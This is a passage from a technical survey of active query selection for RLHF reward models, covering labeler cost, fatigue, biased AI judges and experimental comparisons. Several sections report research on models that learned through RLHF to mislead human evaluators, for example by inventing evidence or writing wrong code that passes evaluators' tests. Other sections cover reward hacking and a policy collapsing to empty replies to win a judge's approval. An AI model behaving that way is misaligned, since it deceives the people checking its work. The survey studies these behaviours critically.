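*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that asks questions until some single decision is good enough under every remaining hypothesis. It also proves a limit on how many more queries this takes than the best strategy. In the example, the three facts give eight hypotheses. If only the best decision is good enough, the team has to ask about layout and references, but never about archaic spelling. If the team accepts any decision that loses at most 0.05, one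 correct answer about the references is enough. The guarantee assumes that answers contain no errors.

### Reusing the reward model for other policies

A correct answer about archaic spelling has no value in the example because no current policy would use archaic spelling. Suppose the team might later use the same reward model to train a policy that writes historical fiction, where a wrong guess about spelling would cause a loss of 1. If the probability of that reuse is above 20%, a correct answer about spelling is worth more than one about the references. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this effect in general. Adding a separate decision cannot reduce the value of an answer, because the team can ignore the answer when making that decision.

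Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study how to collect data that other people will use. If the possible uses are known, they choose experiments that minimize either the average loss over those uses or the loss in the worst one. A labeling team could choose comparisons the same way, using a list of policies it might train.

If the team can't make such a list, plain information gain is a reasonable default, because it doesn't exclude any fact as irrelevant. An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows the danger of specializing too early. They chose 25 measurements of a curve and tested the resulting predictions with two losses, one that weighted all errors equally and one that weighted errors more heavily where the curve was high. The table shows the average losses, where lower is better.

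| How they chose measurements | Equal weights | More weight on high values |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce equally weighted error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce the weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Selection for the weighted loss did best on that loss but worse than random selection on the equally weighted loss. Selection for equal weights beat random selection on both. The problem was small and artificial, and the general-purpose criterion was expected variance reduction rather than information gain.

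A higher information gain doesn't guarantee that an answer is better for every use. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of data is at least as good as another for every decision only if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. Answers about the references from a labeler who is right 95% of the time meet this condition when compared with those from a labeler who is right 70% of the time, because randomly reversing 28% of the first labeler's answers lowers their accuracy to 70%. Layout and references are different facts, so adding noise to an answer about one can't reproduce an answer about the other, and which answer is better depends on the use.

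Blackwell's theorem also assumes that people make the best possible decision with the data. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data can lead to worse results under a fixed, suboptimal decision rule. Training a policy against a single fitted reward model may be such a rule, because it ignores the uncertainty in the scores.

### Conditions that favor each criterion

| Criterion | Conditions that favor it | Main weakness |
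|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the reward | The team will reuse the reward model for policies it can't yet describe, or all errors cost about the same | Uses labels on facts that may never affect a policy |
| Information gain multiplied by loss | The team can estimate what each error costs, and single answers are noisy | The score isn't a value in reward, so it doesn't show when to stop |
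| Variance of the return difference | The team can train or forecast candidate policies, and single answers are noisy | Gives too much weight to large but very unlikely losses |
| Maximum regret | A single serious mistake is unacceptable, and the team trusts its set of possible reward functions | An implausible reward function can determine the query |
| Value at risk | The team has a fixed tolerance for risk and needs a rule for when to stop | Ignores losses rarer than the chosen level allows |
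| Value of one answer | The average result matters, and one answer is reliable enough to change a decision | Can be zero for every query while serious errors remain |
| Average value of several answers | The average result matters, and labelers often make mistakes but do so independently | Takes more computation and fails if labelers share a bias |

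## What labelers can answer and what each answer costs

When a reward model's predictions are most uncertain, the two responses are often nearly equal in quality or need careful checking, so people compare them slowly and inconsistently. Most of the criteria so far assume that every comparison takes the same effort. They also assume that labelers' mistakes follow a simple formula, which fails when a wrong response looks right.

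### Two copies of the same option

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move. At first it treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the possibilities, but only if the person could tell the two apart.

A popular criterion called volume removal favors questions like this. It looks for the query whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses about the reward. For a choice between two options, the score is

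1 − P̄² − (1 − P̄)²,

where P̄ is again the average predicted probability of choosing the first option. The highest possible score is 0.5, at P̄ = 0.5, so volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as entropy sampling. Two identical options always have P̄ = 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues therefore prove that no query scores higher than a choice between two copies of the same behavior, although the answer gives no information. They explain that volume removal works in practice only because the search for a query usually settles on a good local optimum instead of the best score.

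Expected information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the noise in the person's answer. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every meter per second away from the person's preferred speed. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s and a choice between 3 and 7 m/s both score 0.5 on volume removal. But people would choose the speed they like less about 45% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second, so the first answer gives 0.007 bits of information and the second gives 0.70.

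In simulations of four robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster reward learning than choosing them by volume removal. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random selection.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both criteria on people, 15 with two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each criterion in a random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behavior that the robot learned from information gain (p < 0.05). The study did not include random selection, so it is stronger evidence that volume removal produces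 poor questions than that information gain produces especially good ones.

The discount for hard questions also applies only when the difficulty comes from two rewards being close. If a correct proof deserves 3 points more than a subtly wrong one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labelers will choose correctly 95% of the time, even if finding the mistake takes an hour. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

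### Time, agreement and fatigue

Few papers on choosing queries report how long people take to answer them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives times and pay for checking single outputs. Evaluators used the full three minutes allowed to check an answer about a long passage and about nine minutes to check a short program, so checking 1,000 programs would take about 150 hours. The paper gives one minute as an example of the time that anonymous users spend on crowdsourced comparisons. Its evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage, $1.50 for an incorrect one, and up to $9 for a judgment about a program.

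People often disagree even after this much work. In the programming task, the correlation between two evaluators' judgments was 0.63. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If labelers randomly choose the wrong response 20% of the time, each answer gives at most 0.28 bits of information, compared with 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5%.

Labelers' errors may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In two datasets of ratings, they found that labelers' inconsistency had a consistent direction. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though this does not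 show which verdict was right. They expect comparisons to be more reliable when one response is clearly better, which is less often true of pairs selected because they are close.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking some questions again in a later session, with different wording or in a different order. A team that selects questions only for new information would rarely choose a repeat, so it has to reserve part of its budget for repeats.

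Fatigue can make answers worse over the course of a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average number of identical labels in a row rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Long runs became more common from the fifth batch onward for two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. Three people are a small sample, but run length is easy to check in comparisons too. If software randomizes which response appears first, an attentive labeler will pick the same side about twice in a row on average, and a much higher average suggests that the labeler has stopped reading.

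Active selection could make fatigue harder to detect. Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing queries by information gain produces particularly easy questions at the start. If later queries are harder and the labelers are also more tired, a rise in errors could come from either.

Most datasets don't record enough to separate the two. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that timestamps are often available, but records of breaks, workload and time on task usually are not. They also suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many labelers' preferences in the same direction, a shared bias that collecting more answers would not remove. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but reports no new measurements.

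### Ties and response times

One way to make close comparisons less burdensome is to let people answer "about equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' model of this option, a person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(δ + r_B − r_A)),

where δ is the smallest difference that the person notices. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person calls two equally good options equal 46% of the time, but does so only 10% of the time if one leads by 3. The answer is therefore evidence that the rewards are close, whereas a forced choice between close options is mostly noise. In simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers under both criteria.

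Response time could provide similar evidence without extra work from labelers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about the options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is strong. In the simplest version of the model, a choice between options whose rewards differ by 3 takes 60% as long as a choice between options with equal rewards, excluding reading time.

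*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal without assuming an exact formula. It sorts each labeler's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. Sorting within each labeler's answers prevents a quick reader from appearing to have strong preferences about everything. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match standard training.

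Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. The labelers also had to rate individual qualities and explain their choices, which may have hidden a link between speed and preference strength. Asking labelers whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on a test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

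Agreement among the four labelers worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points and letting the reward model match standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. This reduces the labeling work for a team that already collects four judgments per pair. A team that normally collects one would need 2.8 times as many judgments, because it would have to label 70% of the pairs four times each.

### Information per minute

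If queries take different amounts of time, a team should compare them by expected information gain divided by expected answering time. Suppose one query gives 0.6 bits and takes three minutes, while another gives 0.3 bits and takes 30 seconds. The first gives more information per query, but an hour of queries like it gives 12 bits, compared with 36 bits for queries like the second, if the gains don't shrink as answers come in.

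Bıyık and colleagues score each query by its expected information gain minus a cost c, rather than dividing by time. The cost can reflect the answering time or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot stops asking when every available query has a negative score. They prove that this is the right time to stop if the goal is to maximize total information minus total cost. The proof relies on information having diminishing returns, so it does not apply when value is measured in reward, where several noisy answers can be useful together even if one alone is worthless.

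Subtraction also requires choosing how many bits to deduct per minute of the labeler's time. At 0.1 bits per minute, the slow query in the example scores 0.30 and the fast one 0.25, so the slow query still ranks higher. At 0.6 bits per minute, the scores are −1.2 and 0, so the fast query ranks higher. The larger deduction is right if plenty of fast queries are available, because the labeler could provide 0.6 bits per minute by answering them.

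Maximizing information per minute favors questions about superficial qualities, because people can judge layout or tone in seconds, while checking a reference can take several minutes. A team that does this may learn a lot about those qualities and leave factual errors for the policy to exploit. Maximizing the value of information per minute instead reduces this problem. In the earlier example with invented references, giving a labeler checking tools increases that value per minute unless the tools make each answer take about nine times as long.

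### When the response is built to look right

A response that exploits errors in the reward model may also mislead the labeler, because the reward model learned from people's judgments. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

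The readers judged outputs from two training runs, one using a reward model trained for that task and the other using a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI answers. In training, programs earned reward by passing two simple tests that imitated how the students checked code. The table shows how often people misjudged outputs overall and how often they approved wrong ones.

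| Task | Judgment errors before | Judgment errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the model's correctness barely improved. The highest human error rate, 58.5%, is worse than guessing. If three people erred independently at that rate, their majority vote would be wrong 63% of the time, so paying for more answers would make the result less accurate.

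More effort did not prevent these errors. The students could run the programs on tests they wrote themselves. They spent slightly longer on each program written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Incorrect programs often passed all of the students' three to five tests, and they were harder to read. In the reading task, the model learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Everyone within a task had the same time limit, so the study can't show whether a much longer one would have helped.

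ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines the code and raises serious doubts about how the model came to produce these outputs. It reports that training cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. With the full passages, a newer language model and other changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. Reward hacking was also absent when the newer model was trained on the shortened passages, although accuracy stayed close to chance.

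The re-examination did not repeat the human part of the study or the other two training setups. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs, but better evidence about labelers, who approved wrong outputs more often when those outputs were more persuasive. A reward model that cannot check facts is also a realistic worry when labelers are rushed.

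Extra time and internet access may not be enough either. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants could check an AI model's claims at length with unrestricted web searches. Structured guidance for their research did not raise overall accuracy. In the other experiment, showing people opposing arguments did not raise it either. Both experiments tested simple forms of help on questions with two possible answers.

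AI tools that look for errors have had mixed results. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), OpenAI's CriticGPT found more problems than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that split judgments into smaller tasks. Splitting them helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the smaller tasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

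A team that sends overrated responses to labelers should measure the labelers' accuracy on those responses separately, because their average accuracy on ordinary pairs would overstate how reliable their answers to these queries are. The team could include some optimized responses with known errors among the queries and see how often labelers catch the errors with and without tools.

### Telling labelers what to look at

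Labelers may also miss an important difference because they are attending to something else. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this for robots that have already learned from a few demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot detects which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations and uses this information in two ways.

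The first change is to the prior. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that apparently irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then uses information gain to select comparisons that differ in the poorly taught features. In simulation, this improved the reward of the chosen behavior by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five queries. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one setup.

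The second change is to tell the person which features the robot is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. Merker and colleagues tested both changes with 12 people, who answered ten queries for each of two tasks with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. Each change significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the queries easier with an explanation and reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study measured the benefit when that list is right.

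But a person's answer about one feature can differ from their overall preference. Suppose route A scores 2 points higher than B for its distance from people, but 3 points lower for its height above the table. Someone weighing both would choose A 27% of the time, while someone told to consider only distance would choose it 88% of the time. Merker and colleagues account for this by leaving the other features out of their model of the person's answer. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance still peaked after a few explained queries and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

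Some participants noticed the same limitation. One was unsure how much priority the named feature should have, and another preferred to decide personally how to balance the features. Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instructions as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

For the invented references, a team could ask labelers whether each reference exists and supports the claim. The team would still need ordinary comparisons to learn how much weight to give the answers relative to clarity or completeness.

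### Choosing who answers

A team can also choose the labeler. If both answers to a question are equally likely in advance, someone who is right 90% of the time provides about 4.5 times as much information as someone who is right 70% of the time, so the more accurate person is the better choice if their answer costs less than about 4.5 times as much. A labeler's accuracy varies by subject, so the team needs to estimate it for each kind of query by asking questions with known answers or repeating questions.

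Labelers' performance may also vary over the day. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a recommender system that considers labelers' mood and fatigue when assigning queries. It was tested on simulated labelers over two simulated working days, with fatigue rising as they completed more labels. A team using it with real labelers would first have to measure their fatigue.

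Choosing labelers who agree with the majority is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and selecting for agreement would gradually remove the smaller group. Checking labelers against their own earlier answers avoids this, but it can't reveal that two labelers are answering different questions.

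### Biased model judges

The cheapest labeler is often another language model. Its judgments may differ systematically from people's, and developers commonly correct for this by comparing them with human answers on a reference sample. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can undo the correction.

Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do on coding prompts, and 10 points less often on casual ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the two errors cancel, so the reward model learns the right average preference for length. If a selection criterion takes 80% of its queries from coding prompts, the judge chooses the longer answer 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points more often than people do on average, and the reward model learns to overrate length even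 though the judge has not changed.

Du and colleagues therefore estimate people's reward and the judge's deviation from it together. Let A be the information that the comparisons would give about people's reward if the judge's deviation were known, D the information about the deviation, and C the overlap between them. With one number to estimate for each, the information that remains about people's reward is

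A − C²/D.

If A and D are both 4 and C is 3, only 1.75 of the 4 units remain. If C is 4, nothing remains, because we can't tell from the judge's answers whether people like long responses or only the judge does. To find out, we need human labels or different pairs.

Their criterion, NAOD, chooses the set of comparisons that should leave the smallest loss in the trained policy after this adjustment. It gives more weight to errors along features where the policy's likely responses differ. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges and 32 to 512 new human labels. For each learned reward, the table shows the average regret of the policy it implies, in thousandths, and its accuracy at predicting people's choices.

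| Selection rule | Regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal selection | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the adjustment for judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same criterion without the adjustment. Entropy sampling did much worse than random selection, and worse than the reward model before any new labels, which had a regret of 8.86. Weighting errors by their effect on the policy beat D-optimal selection only when the criterion also accounted for the judge's bias.

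These differences in regret are large in relative terms, but NAOD predicted people's choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random selection. Du and colleagues calculated regret against a reward fitted to other human votes and did not train a language model. The label budgets also leave out the 8,575 earlier comparisons, with both human and AI judgments, from which the judges' deviations came.

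NAOD's performance depends on how many past comparisons the team used to learn the judge's deviation. In a small simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, NAOD did about as well as the unadjusted criterion with 960 past comparisons, worse with too few, and better with twice as many. A team using a new judge, or an old judge on a new kind of task, may not have enough past comparisons.

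The calculation of how errors stop canceling also applies to human labelers. If people overrate confident answers on some subjects and underrate them on others, selecting more comparisons from some of those subjects will change the average bias the reward model learns. A team could check for this change by keeping a random sample of comparisons alongside the selected ones.

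## Tests on language models: active selection against random selection

Most of the evidence so far comes from robots, small maps and reward models that nobody used to train a language model. A few recent studies trained language models on comparisons chosen in different ways, and their results conflict. The best selection methods beat random selection with a sixth of the data in one study, but random selection did better in most of the tests in another.

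### Choosing among responses from 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways to choose a pair of responses for each of about 60,000 prompts. The responses came from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An epistemic neural network with 20 heads estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the researchers updated the network after every 64 prompts. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, simulated the labeler by scoring both responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average score counted as the preferred one.

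The researchers trained a new reward model on each finished set of pairs. Separately, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO adjusts the policy so that, relative to the reference policy, the preferred response gains probability compared with the rejected one.

To see how the selection methods differ, suppose a prompt has four responses with estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.8 ± 0.2 for B, −2.0 ± 0.5 for C and 0 ± 1.5 for D.

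- InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain preference probability. Here that is C and D, because the chance that D wins could be anywhere from 50% to 98%.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for each response from within its interval and takes the highest, then repeats this until it has a second response. It picks A and B.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest response in one draw and the lowest in another, so it usually picks A and C.
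- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest chance of winning under the most favorable estimates. It also picks A and C.

MaxMinLCB, which is related to DTS but more cautious, would pick A and B. Three other methods follow fixed rules. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better.

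The table shows the average gap between the judge's scores (from 1 to 5) for the preferred and rejected responses, and the gains from training on each set. The fine-tuning gain is an average over four benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The reward-model gain is on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 0.290.

| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Score gap | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
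|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The four methods with the largest score gaps gave the largest fine-tuning gains, even though labels on such pairs add little information. In the example, the reward model already gives A a 98% chance of beating C. But DPO learns from the text of both responses, so a pair can be useful even when the winner is predictable. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest fine-tuning gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the contrast between good and bad text rather than from the labels.

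InfoMax did worse than random selection at fine-tuning because it favored small, older models, whose quality varies the most. Its preferred responses averaged 3.67, compared with 4.52 under random selection, so DPO learned from mediocre examples. For reward models, InfoMax did slightly better than random selection, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant.

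### Equal results with one-sixth of the data

The claim about one-sixth of the data comes from the fine-tuning results, where models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage at full size also persisted across five selection runs with different random seeds. DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006.

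The gap between random and active selection is smaller with other training methods. Under SimPO, a variant of DPO, the final gains were 0.166 for random selection, 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB, and repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015. The two active methods still got near their best results with far fewer pairs.

The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set without active selection. The final advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the average reward-model gain over five seeds was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run of random selection.

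Tuning may explain part of the difference between these averages and the table. For each active method, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and chose the best by its RewardBench 2 score, the same score they report. Random selection has no settings to tune. DRTS had a standard deviation of 0.025 between seeds. With that much variation, the best of 12 runs that differ only by chance would score about 0.04 above their average, which is enough to account for DRTS's lead in the table. DeltaUCB varied less, so luck would add only about 0.02 to its score. It also beat random selection on three other sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.039, so it probably has a small real advantage.

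### Choosing among the policy's own responses

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge compares pairs of them. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following.

Their active method first keeps the prompts with the highest response entropy, which it estimates by averaging −log π(y | x) over sampled responses. Among those prompts, it then keeps the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A response's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy.

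Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect any loss of general ability. They ran each method three times on each of 27 combinations of task, judge and model.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. For example, with GPT-5 itself as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

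Active selection took about 20.2 times as long as random selection per query-update cycle (180.93 seconds against 8.95) because it has to generate extra responses and compute their scores. The extra time, nearly three minutes, is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels almost instantly. But if people labeled 64 pairs per cycle at a minute each, the labeling would take over an hour and the delay would hardly matter.

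Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing some collapses in general ability. In harmlessness training with Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 percentage points under random selection and rose by 0.06 under active selection. The standard deviation across the random-selection runs was 15.90 points. These figures would result if one run lost about 28 points and two barely changed.

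The win rate does not always reveal such a collapse. In one example with the same model and judge, Gemma-2B's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Empty responses do no harm, which may be why the safety judge preferred them.

Active selection did not reliably prevent collapses. In instruction-following training with DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. Across the 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six with random selection and three with active selection. If each of these averages is due to one failed run, the failure counts are 6 and 3 out of 81 runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

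### Selecting by reward uncertainty in online training

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind is evidence against Oh and colleagues' suggestion that selection adds little because the current policy's responses are already so informative. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and sampled 16 responses per prompt from the current policy. One version of their method sent two of the 16 to a simulated labeler at random. Another sent the pair with the highest variance across an ensemble of 100 small reward networks. The second version reached higher win rates with the same number of labels.

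Random selection can waste a comparison on two responses that mean the same thing. In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and the sampled responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between these two gives almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-based version matched standard training on 200,000. Part of that tenfold reduction comes from collecting comparisons from the current policy throughout training. Asghari and colleagues plot curves for random and uncertainty-based selection, but don't state how many fewer labels uncertainty-based selection needs. They also extrapolate from a fitted curve to predict a 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the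 labeler and judged the final policies, so the win rates would not reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The gain from DRTS depends heavily on which models supply the responses. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest of their 30 models, the average fine-tuning gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. DRTS needs bad responses to contrast with good ones, and samples from a single policy usually differ less in quality than responses from 30 models.

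A mixed pool is less suited to correcting errors that a policy will exploit. Many of its comparisons set a good answer against one from a very weak model, and a stronger policy may never face that choice. In robot experiments, Hu and colleagues found that queries about the policy's recent behavior were more useful than queries from a wider store.

The selection criteria also measure different things. Response entropy is high whenever many different responses are plausible, as with a request for a poem, even if the reward model can judge all of them well. Oh and colleagues also don't divide their entropy estimate by length, so it favors prompts with long answers. The implicit reward is zero for every response when training starts, because the policy and the reference policy are still identical, so the gap between two responses initially gives no information about their quality. Neither quantity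 measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward, which Asghari and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, so their result is weak evidence against the others.

They also suggest that modern base models may be strong enough to need little steering, so random pairs are enough. That fits poorly with the gains in the other two studies, which used models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Model strength may matter more for stability, since two of the worst collapses under random selection were in Gemma-2B. It is not yet known whether active selection helps models of 70 billion parameters or more.

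Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Oh and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting point, while Melikidze and colleagues used a fixed set of benchmarks. The largest gains by far were on one of those benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat responses. Without it, the average fine-tuning gain was still larger for DRTS (0.083) than for random selection (0.036).

All three studies used models as labelers, so none can show whether people would take longer to compare the selected pairs or make more mistakes on them. In one test, Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons.

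### When a program checks the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's answers and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A query is then a problem that needs a reference answer, not a pair of responses. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 30% of the problems in two math datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on one of them, MATH. Perplexity is high when the model gives its own answers a low probability.

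| Problems used | Chosen before training | Chosen during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| Highest entropy | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Yi and colleagues' method | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| All problems | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Standard active selection did no better than random selection when Yi and colleagues chose the problems before training. But when they used the current model to choose problems from each batch, selection by perplexity and selection by entropy both beat random selection for all three models on both datasets, by 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points. A model's uncertainty changes as it learns, so a set of problems chosen in advance soon becomes outdated.

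Part of that advantage comes from a weaker baseline. On MATH, random selection during training did worse than random selection before training, probably because each update used only 30% of a batch. Selecting by perplexity during training beat random selection before training by only 1.3 points.

Yi and colleagues attribute the failure of advance selection to unstable updates. When a model gives a correct answer to which it had assigned a low probability, training changes the model sharply to make that answer more probable. Their method avoids this by choosing problems on which the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This requires reference answers for every candidate problem before selection, so the method saves training computation but not labels. Selecting by perplexity or entropy doesn't require reference answers, so it could save both.

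### Whether selection delays over-optimization

None of these experiments tests whether well-chosen queries allow stronger optimization before the policy's quality falls. A benchmark score at the end of a run cannot show this, because one method could score higher under weak optimization but collapse sooner under strong optimization. Two studies from an earlier section come closer. Liu and colleagues found a large benefit from labeling responses on which the reward model and the base policy conflicted, but they did not vary the strength of optimization. Wolf and colleagues tracked policies far from their starting point, but they compared ways of reusing each round's comparisons rather than ways of choosing queries.

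Asghari and colleagues had a related problem, where performance collapsed after a certain amount of online training. They solved it by changing how the policy learns rather than which comparisons it learns from. Their training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. They added a small positive constant to this signal, so training slightly reinforces both responses when they are equally good.

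The closest test of targeted pairs is Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a policy to find responses that one reward model overrates, by maximizing

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually above 1. R₁ also has to exceed the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. With λ = 2, a response that scores 1.5 on the first model and −1 on the second earns 3.5. If both models score it at 1.5, it earns −1.5, so the search avoids errors that the two models share.

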